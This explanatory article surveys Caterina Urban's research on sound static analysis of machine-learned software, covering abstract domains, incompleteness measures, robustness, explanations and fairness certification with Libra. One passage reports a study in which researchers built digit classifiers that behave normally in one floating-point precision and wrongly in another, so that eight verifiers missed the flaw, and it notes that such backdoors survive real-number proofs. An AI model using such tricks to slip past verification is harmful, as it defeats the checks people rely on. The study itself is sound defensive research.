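# Caterina Urban on what static analysis can and cannot guarantee about machine learning

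## What a sound analysis promises, and why it is incomplete

Static analysis is automatic reasoning about all of a program's executions without running it. Caterina Urban, a computer scientist at Inria and the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, designs static analyses with a mathematical guarantee, and since 2018 much of her work has dealt with machine-learned software. Her doctoral thesis was on proving that ordinary programs terminate. Her later papers cover neural networks, the scripts that prepare data for them, and ways to measure how far an analysis falls short of the exact answer.

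Urban's summer-school course, *Abstract Interpretation and Applications in Security, Data Science, and Machine Learning* (2025), begins with two examples of harm caused by software errors. The Ariane 5 rocket failure in June 1996 lost more than $370 million, and the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine killed four people between 1985 and 1987. Testing covers only the runs that testers try, while a proof would cover every run. But by Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it behaves correctly.

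A verification tool therefore has to give up full automation, generality or completeness, according to Urban and Miné (2021) in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*. Without full automation, a person helps with the proof, as users of proof assistants do. Without generality, the tool handles only some programs. Completeness means that the tool proves the property whenever it holds. An incomplete tool sometimes warns about a correct program (a false alarm) or never finishes. Urban and Miné still require every formal method to be sound, meaning that whatever it establishes is true of the program's actual executions.

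Urban gives up completeness in the analysis she describes in *Static Analyses for the Properties, Programs, and People of Tomorrow*, the summary of her work for the French habilitation, a senior academic qualification. The analysis answers either "yes" or "unknown". A "yes" is a proof, while an "unknown" comes with a warning that may or may not point to a real error. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a tool that always answered "unknown" would be sound. Urban says the hard part is making the analysis precise enough to answer "unknown" as rarely as possible.

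She works in abstract interpretation, a theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in the late 1970s. It replaces a mathematical description of everything the program can do, which is usually far too large to compute, with a coarser description that is certain to contain it. For a variable X, the analysis might keep only the lowest and highest value that X can have at each point of the program. It then has to assume that every value in between can occur. If X is only ever 3 or 5, the interval [3, 5] cannot show that it is never 4. The kind of approximation is called the abstract domain. Intervals require little computation. Polyhedra, which record linear relations between variables such as x + y ≤ 10, are more precise but require much more.

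A sound analysis proves a program correct when all the program's real behaviours lie within the computed ones and all the computed ones lie within the permitted ones. A computed behaviour outside the permitted set may be real or may be a product of the approximation, and the analysis cannot determine which.

Urban (2024) explains this with a shopping bill in *Formal Methods for Machine Learning Pipelines*, a set of lectures for a summer school on verification. Items at €2.25, €2.95, €3.65 and €5.35 come to €14.20, and rounding each price up to the next euro gives €16. The rounded total is never less than the real one, so checking it against a budget catches every overspend, but it can also raise false alarms. A buyer with €15, say, would get a false alarm here, which rounding up to the next half euro would avoid because the total is then exactly €15.

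### The standard set by avionics

Urban measures machine learning against aircraft software, where formal methods are already part of certification. The international standard DO-178 describes how developers must verify such software. They traditionally relied on huge test campaigns and reviews, which took up more than half the total cost of development. In the 2010s, the revision DO-178C and its supplement DO-333 allowed formal methods, with an emphasis on sound ones. Under the standard, a proof about source code counts for the binary code on the aircraft only if the compilation is also certified.

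Urban and Miné hold up the analyser Astrée as a model. It checks C programs for run-time errors such as arithmetic overflow and invalid array accesses. It combines more than 40 abstract domains and handles programs of a few million lines with very few false alarms. Engineers use it in a chain with other tools. Frama-C, a deductive verifier, proves individual functions correct on the assumption that no pointer is invalid and no arithmetic overflows, and Astrée proves that assumption. CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked correctness proof, then ensures that both results also hold for the binary. Urban and Miné conclude from this practice that verification of safety-critical software must be sound, "including with respect to floating-point computations", and automated.

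Developers measure how often a trained model is right on test data, and the resulting figure holds for inputs that resemble that data. Urban and Miné call such guarantees probabilistic and bound to the training data. They argue that these guarantees cannot ensure an acceptable failure rate under all circumstances, which developers of critical software have to show. Their argument depends more on the tie to the data than on probability. A malfunctioning sensor, one of their examples, can feed a network inputs unlike any its developers collected, and the accuracy figure does not apply to those inputs. A proof over a region of inputs covers every point in the region, including points nobody sampled.

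### A network as a program without loops

A static analyser can treat a trained neural network as an unusually simple program. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant, and in most current designs that the survey covers applies the function ReLU, which is max(0, x). Once training has fixed the weights, each such neuron can be written as an assignment that computes the sum, followed by a conditional that replaces it with zero if it is negative. The program has no loops, and its last line compares the outputs. In the slides for her habilitation defence, Urban (2025) writes out a network from a collaboration with Airbus that warns of runway overruns. It has six inputs, including the aircraft's weight, its speed and the slope of the runway, and takes twenty assignments to write.

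Urban's lectures on machine learning also start from Rice's theorem, which is about programs in general. For loop-free ReLU networks in real-number arithmetic, verification is decidable, and some verifiers are both sound and complete. But the problem is NP-complete, and the complete tools in the 2021 survey generally needed hours where incomplete ones needed minutes. So for these networks, Urban accepts incompleteness in order to scale, even though it is mathematically avoidable.

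A small example from Urban's lectures shows what she pays. The network has two inputs, x₀ and x₁, and the question is whether its prediction stays the same while both range over [0, 1]. With shorter names for the neurons, it computes:

- a = x₀ + x₁ + 4
- b = 0.5x₀ + 0.5x₁ + 3
- c = 2a + 3b
- d = a − b
- first output = c − d − 14
- second output = 0.5c − 1.5d − 8

The larger output is the prediction. A ReLU follows each of a, b, c and d, but these values are never negative, so the ReLUs change nothing. The table gives the bounds from two analyses. One passes intervals from neuron to neuron. The other also keeps every neuron as a formula over the inputs, a technique Urban takes from a 2019 paper by Li and colleagues.

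| Neuron | Intervals only | Formula over the inputs | Bounds from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | [4, 6] | x₀ + x₁ + 4 | [4, 6] |
| b | [3, 4] | 0.5x₀ + 0.5x₁ + 3 | [3, 4] |
| c | [17, 24] | 3.5x₀ + 3.5x₁ + 17 | [17, 24] |
| d | [0, 3] | 0.5x₀ + 0.5x₁ + 1 | [1, 2] |
| First output | [0, 10] | 3x₀ + 3x₁ + 2 | [2, 8] |
| Second output | [−4, 4] | x₀ + x₁ − 1 | [−1, 1] |

With intervals only, the two outputs overlap. As far as the analysis can tell, the first might be 0 while the second is 4, so it raises an alarm. The damage happens at d. The neuron a reaches 6 only when both inputs are 1, and b drops to 3 only when both are 0, yet interval arithmetic subtracts the one extreme from the other and gets 3, a value that no input produces. The formulas remember that a and b rise together. They put the first output at 2 or more and the second at 1 or less, so the first always wins and the alarm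 was false. (Subtracting one formula from the other gives 2x₀ + 2x₁ + 3, so the margin is never below 3.)

The repair works this well because every neuron in the network stays active, meaning its value before the ReLU is positive. When a neuron's interval includes both negative and positive values, max(0, x) is not linear over it, so the technique gives that neuron a fresh symbol and loses the information about how it depends on the inputs. More elaborate domains aim to keep some of that information. For example, DeepPoly, by Singh and colleagues, keeps a lower and an upper formula for each neuron.

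### Measuring the imprecision

An analysis that never raises a false alarm is the exception. *Elusive but Coverable* (2026), a paper on the theory of complete analyses, calls the situation rare, a limit and an ideal. Urban and three co-authors start from the same premise in *A Formal Framework to Measure the Incompleteness of Abstract Interpretations* (2023), and ask how large the loss is. Their answer builds on a notion called partial completeness. Write f for what the program really does, f♯ for the analysis, and γ(x) for the set of concrete values that an abstract element x, such as an interval, stands for. The analysis is ε-partial complete if, for every x,

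δ( f(γ(x)), γ(f♯(x)) ) ≤ ε

Here δ is a distance between the exact result and the computed one. The basic requirement is only that it is never negative and that anything is at distance zero from itself.

Urban's habilitation uses a short loop as an example. Two variables x and y start at 0. On each pass x goes up by 1, while y goes up by 1 as long as x is at most 4 and down by 1 after that. The loop runs while x ≤ 9 and y ≥ 0. The best convex description of the values is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (5, 5) and (10, 0). Urban compares the upright boxes that enclose each result. The box around the triangle measures 10 by 5, an area of 50. An analysis with octagons, a domain that allows only constraints such as x + y ≤ 10 or y − x ≤ 0, gives a box of area 80, which is 60% larger, so it is 60-partial complete. An analysis with polyhedra gives a box of area 60, which is 20% larger, so it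 is 20-partial complete. The octagon box is 33.33% larger than the polyhedra box, so the octagon analysis is also 33.33-partial complete relative to the polyhedra one.

Imprecision comes from the individual steps of an analysis as well as from the domain, and it accumulates. Octagons could have expressed the triangle exactly, since all its sides are constraints of the form the domain permits, but the analysis did not find it. The interval domain can express [2, 8] for the first output of the lecture network, but interval analysis returned [0, 10].

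The percentages also depend on the choice of distance. An analysis that returned the whole 10-by-5 box would get a perfect score of zero on this measure, although the box has twice the area of the triangle. A low score also doesn't rule out a false alarm. Whether an excess causes one depends on the margin by which the property holds, so a 20% excess can be harmless for one property while a 1% excess causes a false alarm for another.

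In other work Urban looks for programs where the loss need not occur. *Monotonicity and the Precision of Program Analysis* (Campion, Dalla Preda, Urban and colleagues, 2024) compares ReLU with the absolute value. Interval analysis computes the true bounds for ReLU, but not always for the absolute value. Given the inputs −7 and 7, the only real output is 7, but the smallest interval containing the inputs is [−7, 7], so the analysis returns [0, 7]. If the program then divides by the result, the analyst gets a warning about a division by zero that can never happen. When the inputs all have the same sign, the analysis is exact for the absolute value too, because the function is monotone on those inputs, meaning that its output either never falls or never rises as the input increases. The paper proves that every monotone program admits a complete analysis, over a class of domains that treat variables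 separately and are at least as precise as intervals.

A monotone program admits a complete interval analysis, but not every interval analysis of it is complete. The habilitation states the result more strongly, as if analysing a monotone program could not produce false alarms. The lecture network is a counterexample to that reading. Both of its outputs rise with both inputs, so a complete interval analysis exists, and evaluating the network at (0, 0) and (1, 1) gives the output ranges [2, 8] and [−1, 1]. The ordinary neuron-by-neuron analysis of the same network is still imprecise. Also, a network with weights of mixed sign need not be monotone.

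The newest paper in this line, *Abstract Lipschitz Continuity* (Campion, Mastroeni and colleagues, 2026), again with Urban as co-author, replaces monotonicity with a condition on how fast differences grow. The distance between properties of two outputs must be at most k times the distance between the corresponding properties of the inputs. Under mild assumptions on the distance, a program that meets this condition for a given abstraction has a complete analysis on it. If the analyst must use a different abstraction, the best analysis there loses precision by at most k times the largest distance between an input and its approximation. The paper also gives rules for proving the condition piece by piece along the program text, but these need side conditions because feeding one program's output into another does not always preserve the property. These results concern the best analysis that a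 domain allows, and an implemented analyser may do worse.

### Sound for which arithmetic

The discussion so far assumes that the analysis is sound. Urban and Miné note that a tool may be sound only for an idealised version of the program, such as one that computes with real numbers, and that this limitation must then be stated. Such limitations are common for neural networks. Urban and Miné report that complete verifiers typically give no guarantees about floating-point arithmetic, the approximate arithmetic that computers actually use. Incomplete methods are "often" also sound for floating-point arithmetic, and their examples include DeepPoly and a related domain, DeepZ.

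A floating-point number keeps a fixed number of binary digits, so the order of operations can change a result. In the common 64-bit format, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is 0, because the first addition rounds away the 1. The result is 1 if the same sum is reordered as 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier theoretically sound if it bounds the exact real-number output of a network, and practically sound if it bounds every output that the deployed network can produce. They prove that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness, both for interval analysis and for the more refined domains that rest on it. The gap remains even though the better verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations, because the machine that runs the network may use a different precision or add the terms in a different order. On parallel hardware,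 that order can change from one run to the next.

To test this, Szász and colleagues altered a classifier of handwritten digits so that it behaves normally in one numerical environment and wrongly in another. One version gets 98.11% of the test digits right in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. The researchers ran eight well-known verifiers on such networks, each time with the misbehaviour tied to a precision that the verifier did not use. All eight, including DeepPoly and DeepZ, missed it. They also missed the hardest of three networks whose behaviour depends on the order of additions. That result matters less in practice, because this network never misbehaved in any of the eight environments that the researchers tried.

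An attacker built these networks for the purpose, so the finding does not mean that ordinary verified networks routinely go wrong. In the lecture example, the outputs are at least 3 apart, a gap too large for rounding in 64-bit arithmetic to close. But a sound analysis is supposed to cover all executions, including hostile ones. When someone receives a network from a party they do not trust, a proof about the real-number version does not rule out a backdoor.

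Interval propagation is also sound for the deployed network if the deployment is deterministic and the verifier performs additions in the same order, with the same precision and rounding. Szász and colleagues do not offer a verifier that does this, and they expect practically sound tools to need strong assumptions about the environment. Research continues, for instance in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026). Avionics already has a rule for the equivalent problem in ordinary software, under which a proof about the source code does not carry over to the binary without a certified compiler. Applied to neural networks, the same rule would require developers to fix the order of every sum on the aircraft's hardware.

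## Local robustness and why she finds it insufficient

Most formal work on neural networks tries to prove that small changes to an input leave the prediction as it was. Urban calls this local prediction stability, and much of the literature calls it local robustness. Take an input x, which is a list of numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, and a radius ε. The network is stable at x if it gives the same prediction to every x′ with

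max |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ ε

Each number may rise or fall by up to ε, independently of the others, so the permitted inputs fill a box centred on x. The definition in Urban's lectures also allows other distance measures. An analyser proves stability by bounding the outputs over the whole box, as in the previous section's example.

Such a proof covers only the inputs in the box, and it does not show that the prediction is right. It establishes that the network is right throughout the box only if someone already knows that the network is right about x and that the correct answer is the same throughout the box. Otherwise, it shows only that the network gives the same answer throughout the box. A classifier that gives the same answer to every input passes the test at every x, for every ε.

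Only a useless classifier, one that gives every image the same answer, can be stable at every possible image for a fixed ε. A chain of images, each within ε of the next, connects any two images, and if the classifier were stable everywhere, the prediction couldn't change at any step. A useful classifier therefore has to be unstable near the border between two classes, and a guarantee for the whole input space has to take some other form.

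The boxes also cover very little of the input space. A handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs. With ε = 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, one box fills at most 0.2⁷⁸⁴ of the space, or about 10⁻⁵⁴⁸, and ten thousand boxes fill at most about 10⁻⁵⁴⁴. Nearly all of the remaining space is noise that no working camera would produce, so these figures are of little use for judging normal operation. They matter more for a broken sensor, which is the case that worries Urban and Miné.

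### How far the proofs scale

Urban's lectures add a layer to the two-input network from the previous section to show how complete and incomplete verifiers differ. The old outputs are p = 3x₀ + 3x₁ + 2 and q = x₀ + x₁ − 1. The new layer computes r = max(0, q), and the new outputs are 0.5p − 2r + 1 and r. Both inputs again range over [0, 1], so q lies between −1 and 1 and the neuron may be active or inactive.

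The technique that keeps formulas over the inputs now has to replace r with a fresh symbol between 0 and 1. It puts the first output in [0, 5] and the second in [0, 1], which overlap, so it raises an alarm. (Urban gives [−1, 4] for the first output, the result without the added 1.) DeepPoly keeps more information by recording that r is never above 0.5q + 0.5, a straight line on or above the ReLU over this range. Substituting the line for r shows that the first output is at least 0.5x₀ + 0.5x₁ + 2, and so at least 2, while the second is at most 1, so the alarm was false.

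A complete verifier can instead split the inputs into those that make q negative and the rest. The network is linear in each case, so the verifier can compute the exact bounds. With n undetermined neurons, though, there can be as many as 2ⁿ cases. In Urban and Miné's 2021 survey, complete tools took hours and incomplete ones took minutes on networks with hundreds or thousands of neurons.

Leading tools now combine the two approaches on graphics processors, computing bounds with linear formulas and splitting into cases where the bounds are too loose. One such tool, α,β-CROWN, won the field's annual competition in both 2025 and 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the latest edition had 30 benchmarks containing 3,618 problems. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for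 a wrong one. Many problems are about local stability, and others involve safety rules or control systems. The table gives the sizes of some of the networks.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Tiny ImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
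| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The VGG16 problems range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. When only one pixel changes, the verifier has a very small set of inputs to cover. The vision transformers are about two thousand times smaller than VGG16, but transformers are so hard to verify that the team that proposed them had to cut them to two or three layers. The permitted change for the transformers is 1/255, a single step on the usual brightness scale. The team also removed images that a simple method could verify and images for which an attack succeeded, so the remaining problems are harder than average.

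Competition scores are relative too. The best tool on each benchmark gets 100 however many of the problems it solved.

None of the benchmarks is a large language model, which would be at least hundreds of thousands of times larger than the sentence classifier in the table. Besides the difficulty of size, it is unclear which box of numbers around a sentence would contain the sentences with the same meaning. Some tools handle larger networks by giving weaker guarantees. For example, NNV, from Vanderbilt University, has a mode that scales better but gives only probabilistic guarantees, which Urban and Miné consider insufficient for critical software.

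The competition has also had to deal with rounding. Its organisers used to allow counterexamples a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another got credit for refuting it. Since 2026, a counterexample can overturn a proof only if it violates the original specification, with no tolerance, when the organisers run the network on a fixed software version. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this run also uses finite-precision arithmetic, so borderline cases can still depend on the machine. The developers of PyRAT, an abstract-interpretation tool that came third, say that it is sound for floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors. A team at Stony Brook University built the second-placed tool, vibecheck, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

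### Urban's objections

Faster verifiers would not address Urban's main objections, which concern local robustness itself. The 2021 survey calls for global properties, guarantees about behaviour under all circumstances, and perturbations that are not defined by a distance. The first two respond to the fact that a local robustness proof covers only a single box of inputs, while the third concerns which inputs the box contains.

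Suppose a camera takes a picture in weaker light and every pixel drops by 0.25. A box with ε = 0.25 contains the darker picture, but it also contains every pattern of noise up to that strength. A network might handle all the darker pictures but fail on some of the noisy ones. It would then be impossible to prove the network robust over the whole box, even though it handles the change that matters.

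*Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by putting extra layers in front of the network. For darkening, these layers take one number β and compute max(0, xᵢ − β) for each pixel. The combined network has β as its input, and an ordinary verifier can analyse it. This method certified ranges two to three orders of magnitude larger than those from converting the same change into a distance. Splitting the range into pieces improved the results by a further 100 to 300%.

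Even a proof about the right kind of change can mislead. Urban's lectures follow the methods for local stability with a slide headed "Not Enough!", which shows a row of 8s. Munakata, Urban and colleagues (2023) make the argument behind it in *Verifying Attention Robustness of Deep Neural Networks against Semantic Perturbations*, a collaboration with the company Fujitsu. They darken a handwritten 8 step by step, and the network keeps labelling it 8. At some point the image can become too dark for a person to read, and the label may still match by chance. A stability proof would count that whole range in the network's favour.

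Urban writes in the habilitation that this collaboration showed her the "inadequacy" of robust predictions as a guarantee of trustworthiness in practice. It led her to ask whether the explanation of a prediction is also stable.

### Stable explanations

The explanation here is a saliency map, which gives each pixel a number for how strongly a small change in that pixel would change a class's score. This number is the gradient of the score with respect to the pixel, often in absolute value. Munakata and colleagues compare the map after a change to the image with the map they would expect. Darkening the image should leave the map unchanged, and shifting the image should shift the map with it. The explanation is stable over a range of changes if the distance between the actual and expected maps never exceeds a threshold δ.

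In her lectures, Urban works through a network that reads four pixels, with values 0.25, 1, 0.5 and 0.75. Its map for the winning class is (4, 6, 5, 5). Lowering the brightness by 0.25 switches off one hidden neuron and changes the map to (1, 5, 3, 4). The distance between the two maps is √(3² + 1² + 2² + 1²), or about 3.87, which is below the threshold of 4, so the explanation still counts as stable. Further darkening switches off a second neuron and raises the distance to 6.56.

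The weights in the example also determine where these changes happen. The map jumps first at β = 1/14, or about 0.07, and again at about 0.44. The prediction changes only at 0.6. Between 0.44 and 0.6 the network gives its old answer on a different basis, which a check of the prediction alone would miss.

However, the result depends heavily on the threshold. With δ = 3.8 instead of 4, the stable range would end at 0.07 instead of 0.44. This is because a ReLU network is linear and its gradient is constant within each region of inputs that share an activation pattern, so the map changes in jumps between regions.

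The constant gradient also makes verification possible. For darkening, the verifier needs only one sample per region, because the map is the same everywhere in it. For shifts, it must solve an optimisation problem, because the expected map moves. The method starts from the unchanged image and steps into neighbouring regions by switching one neuron at a time between active and inactive. To save time, it heads outwards until it finds the border where stability ends, then follows that border. Pockets of instability can remain inside, so finding the border does not prove that everything within it is stable.

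Munakata and colleagues tried this on networks with 100 to 14,824 neurons, trained on small images of digits and clothes. They took ten images from each data set, combined two kinds of change at a time (darkening, shifting or adding a patch), and allowed two hours per run. Following the border reduced the number of regions to explore, but the median time still grew exponentially with the number of neurons. They conclude that the method does not yet scale to networks of practical size, such as VGG16. VGG16 is already a competition benchmark for ordinary stability proofs, so work on the stronger property has so far been limited to much smaller networks. According to the habilitation, work on more scalable methods continues.

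Munakata and colleagues also argue that unstable explanations can serve as a warning. They observed that a change that disrupts the saliency map is more likely to cause a misclassification when combined with another change. This is plausible, because a network that has started to rely on the wrong pixels is vulnerable to anything that alters them. But the experiments measure running time and how many regions the method verifies, and do not test how often a disrupted saliency map precedes a misclassification.

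A stable explanation need not be a correct one. The classifier that always gives the same answer passes this test too, provided its scores are constant. Its saliency map is zero everywhere, before and after any change. A less extreme case is a linear classifier that recognises wolves by the snow behind them. Its gradient never changes, so its explanation is perfectly stable under darkening and wrong from the start. (It would fail for shifts, where the map is supposed to move.)

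The property only compares each new map with the original, so a person has to judge whether the original highlights the pixels that ought to matter. If an engineer finds that it does, a proof of stability extends that finding to nearby images, up to the threshold. This is a real gain over a bare label, although it also depends on the gradient being a good measure of what the network relies on.

### The inputs that fix a prediction

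Urban's more recent work uses another kind of explanation, called an abductive explanation, which comes with a proof. It is a set of inputs that is enough to determine the prediction, whatever values the other inputs take within their ranges. The set must also be minimal, so removing any member would break the guarantee. There may be several such sets, and their sizes can differ.

An analyser can find one by elimination. It starts with all the inputs fixed at their actual values, frees one, and checks whether the prediction stays the same over the whole resulting region. If it does, the input stays free; otherwise the analyser fixes it again. It then tries the next input. Urban does this for the runway-overrun network, with every input scaled between −1 and 1. In her example, altitude and slope are −1, while weight, temperature, speed and wind are 1. The exact answer is that altitude alone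 determines the prediction.

An incomplete analysis may return "unknown" even when the prediction is fixed. The analyser then has to keep an input that it could have freed, so it ends with a larger set that is no longer minimal. The set is still sufficient, because the analyser frees an input only after proving that its value does not matter. The order in which the analyser tries the inputs can also change the result, which is why two of the analyses in the table have two possible answers.

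| Analysis | Inputs that remain fixed |
|---|---|
| Exact | altitude |
| DeepPoly | altitude and speed, or altitude and slope |
| Formulas over the inputs | altitude, speed and slope, or weight, altitude and speed |
| Intervals | altitude, speed and slope |

Combining DeepPoly with the formulas gives the same sets as DeepPoly alone.

The proof shows only that fixing altitude is sufficient to preserve the prediction. Evaluating the weights on Urban's slide shows why altitude is the exact answer. Within the permitted ranges, the network changes its prediction only in a sliver next to the corner where slope is −1 and the other five inputs are 1. Even at the corner, its estimate exceeds the runway length of 1,864 by only about 0.15. The example input differs from that corner only in altitude, so holding altitude at −1 is enough to stay clear of it. If the example had differed only in wind, the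 explanation would have been wind.

Altitude otherwise has little influence on this network. The first-layer weights for altitude are 0.10, 0.09 and 0.34, compared with 2.03, 2.12 and 2.62 for speed. An engineer who concluded from the explanation that altitude matters most would be mistaken, even though the proof is correct. Like a saliency map, an abductive explanation describes what the network does, so a network with a wrong rule has a provably sufficient explanation for each wrong answer.

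A list of inputs also leaves out how they act together. Urban's research plan therefore includes explanations made of neurons. Each is a minimal set of ReLUs whose state is enough to control the outcome. In the runway network, two neurons in the first layer suffice for an input of all zeros. Each neuron tests a weighted sum of the inputs, so these explanations can express relations between inputs, such as speed and slope. She is also working with a computer science institute in Toulouse on explanation tools whose code comes with a proof in Rocq, a proof assistant.

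## Fairness as a formal property, and what proving it costs

A useful classifier cannot be stable against every small change at every input, so a guarantee for the whole input space has to limit the changes in another way. One option is to let only a chosen input vary. Urban, Christakis and colleagues (2020), in *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks*, use this as a definition of fairness. Write N(x) for the network's prediction on input x. The network is biased in feature i if there are two inputs x and x′ such that

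xⱼ = x′ⱼ for every j ≠ i, and N(x) ≠ N(x′)

If no such pair exists, the network has dependency fairness with respect to i. For example, if age is the sensitive feature in a lending decision, any two applicants who differ only in age must get the same decision, however large the age gap. The user can also choose several sensitive features, and the two inputs may then differ in all of them.

The definition comes from a 2017 paper on software testing by Galhotra and colleagues, who called it causal fairness. Urban and her co-authors renamed it because it doesn't presuppose a causal model. They chose the definition partly because it needs no oracle, meaning that nobody has to specify the right decision for an applicant. They also consider it well suited to static analysis and stronger than group fairness, which compares statistics such as approval rates between groups.

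### How Libra looks for bias

The obvious way to check the property is to work backwards from each decision, computing the set of applicants who receive it and then removing their ages. If the two sets then overlap, some loan amount leads to approval at one age and denial at another. But each ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with 80 ReLUs has up to 2⁸⁰ cases, or about 10²⁴.

Libra, the tool that Urban and colleagues built, runs a cheap forward analysis first to cut this number down:

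1. Bound every neuron over a region of inputs, starting with the whole space. If only one prediction is possible, the region is fair.
2. Otherwise, count the undetermined ReLUs. If there are at most U, keep the region for the backward analysis. If there are more, split it in half along a non-sensitive input and try again. Leave it out if it has already reached the minimum size L.
3. Group the remaining regions by activation pattern, so that one backward analysis serves a whole group.
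4. For each group, run a polyhedra analysis backwards from each possible prediction to the inputs.
5. In each region, drop every constraint on the sensitive feature. Report any overlap between different predictions as bias.

Libra never splits along the sensitive feature, so two applicants who differ only in age always fall into the same region. Separate processors can therefore check the regions independently.

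The paper's example is a toy credit network with four ReLUs and two inputs, the amount requested and the applicant's age, both scaled from 0 to 1. The settings are U = 2 and L = 0.25. Over the whole space, interval analysis leaves all four ReLUs undetermined, so Libra splits the amounts at 0.5. The lower half has one undetermined ReLU, which is within the limit U. The upper half still has four, so Libra splits it at 0.75. The region from 0.5 to 0.75 has two, which is also within the limit, but the top quarter still exceeds it and is too small to split again.

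One backward analysis then covers both remaining regions. The lower half is fair because the network approves everyone there. In the other region, age affects the decision for amounts of 0.54 and above, which make up 21% of the input space. Libra does not determine whether the top quarter is fair.

Urban includes that quarter in her habilitation, where she says that the network discriminates by age above an amount of 0.53, or in about 47% of the space. The slides for a talk on the work by Urban, Christakis and colleagues show the weights, which put the threshold at 0.535. For an amount of 0.75, the network approves applicants with a scaled age below about 0.47 and denies older ones. Above 0.993 it denies everyone, so there is no age bias at the very top and the true share is nearer 46%. (The weights have only two decimals, so a difference this small may come from rounding.)

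Urban and colleagues describe the analysis as exact in practice for ReLU networks on the regions it completes. The polyhedra keep the undetermined cases separate, so a reported bias is normally real. The percentages are less precise because Libra measures a box drawn around each biased region. The soundness proof assumes real-number arithmetic, and any guarantee covers only the completed regions.

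### Fair data and biased networks

To test Libra, the researchers built a version of a German credit data set with no age bias. They kept the largest group of people with the same value for age and copied their records for every other age value. In a second version, they randomly assigned bad credit scores to people aged 60 and over who asked for more than €1,000, until 20% of the records had a counterpart that differed only in age and outcome. They typically trained eight networks on each data set, each with 17 inputs and 20 hidden ReLUs, which was small enough for Libra to cover the whole space.

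For loans above €1,000, the networks trained on the biased data were biased on a median of 23.41% of the input space. The median for networks trained on the fair data was 6.72%, and even the least biased of them had 2.21%. Urban and her co-authors attribute this remaining bias to training. The data covers only a small part of the input space, and elsewhere the network can learn a dependence on age without conflicting with any record.

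Full dependency fairness is a strict requirement. If age has any influence on the scores near the border between approval and denial, it will change the decision for some possible applicant, and the network will fail. In practice, the list of biased regions will therefore often be more useful than the yes-or-no answer.

Libra cannot determine whether a dependence is wrong, so the researchers leave it to the user to decide whether a bias is intended. On data about criminal reoffending, they tested whether the number of prior offences affected the predicted risk for white defendants. It did, in a median of 17.7% of that group's part of the input space, even for networks trained on fair data. They had expected this, since prior offences are a natural basis for predicting new ones.

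### The price of the whole input space

In her 2025 defence slides, Urban contrasts runs over the whole input space with runs over 1% of it:

| Hidden ReLUs | Share of whole space analysed | Time for whole space | Time for 1% of the space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 61.3% | 10 h 25 min | 3 min 41 s |
| 320 | 24.2% | 9 h 42 min | 21 min |
| 1,280 | 0% | over 13 h | 3 h 32 min |

The measurements come from the original fairness work, which used a 12-core machine and a 13-hour limit. The preprint, *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (2019), shows that the smaller runs completed 98.2 to 99.3% of their 1%, so they too were slightly incomplete.

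The first two whole-space runs stopped before the time limit. The regions they missed had reached the minimum size with too many undetermined ReLUs, so more time at the same settings would not have helped. To cover them, the user would have to allow smaller regions or more undetermined ReLUs, and either change can increase the computation needed.

Urban and colleagues conclude that the size of the region affects how much computation the analysis needs more than the size of the network does. The network's shape also matters. In another experiment, Libra covered at most 37% of the space for a network with 40 ReLUs in four layers, but almost 50% for one with 45 ReLUs in nine layers. In a narrow network, the state of one neuron determines the state of more neurons in later layers, so fewer activation patterns remain.

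Even so, this was a large advance. The paper cites an earlier method that gave definite guarantees for other fairness criteria, but that method had scaled only to networks with two hidden neurons.

Later work improved the forward analysis. In *Reduced Products of Abstract Domains for Fairness Certification of Neural Networks*, Mazzucato and Urban combined several abstract domains so that each could tighten the others' bounds. Urban says this improved precision by over 10%. When the original Libra split a region, it took the non-sensitive inputs in turn. ReCIPH, a splitting method from 2022, uses information from the abstract domain to choose which input to split, and it reduced the number of regions by one to two orders of magnitude.

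Other researchers have worked on the same problem. In *DeepGemini*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report better efficiency and scalability than earlier fairness certifiers. *Fairify: Fairness Verification of Neural Networks* uses the fact that many neurons stay inactive throughout a small region. Its method removes those neurons, then either certifies the remaining network as fair or produces a counterexample. The evaluation covers 25 real-world networks.

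Urban judged in 2025 that her approach was still limited to networks with few inputs and hundreds of hidden neurons. That rules out most image classifiers, but networks used for credit decisions and some engineering calculations can be small enough.

### Altitude as the sensitive feature

Airbus supplied a case of the second kind. The runway-overrun network from the earlier sections is a surrogate, a small network that replaces a slower calculation of braking distance. Urban reports that she used Libra and the later improvements to certify that changing only the altitude, within a certain range, never changes the predicted overrun risk.

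The network in Urban's slides has only 12 hidden ReLUs. The table shows how much of its input space each version analysed, and how fast. Every input ranges from −1 to 1, so a region of size 1 covers half that range.

| L | U | Intervals | Combined domains | Combined domains with ReCIPH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 46.9% in 0.08 s | 90.6% in 0.26 s | 90.6% in 0.12 s |
| 1 | 6 | 46.9% in 0.16 s | 90.6% in 0.35 s | 90.6% in 0.20 s |
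| 0.5 | 2 | 76.9% in 8.88 s | 100% in 2.10 s | 100% in 1.61 s |
| 0.5 | 6 | 84.4% in 64.67 s | 100% in 2.10 s | 100% in 1.62 s |

The more precise domains were also faster with the smaller regions, because better bounds allow the forward pass to settle more regions and leave fewer for the slow backward pass.

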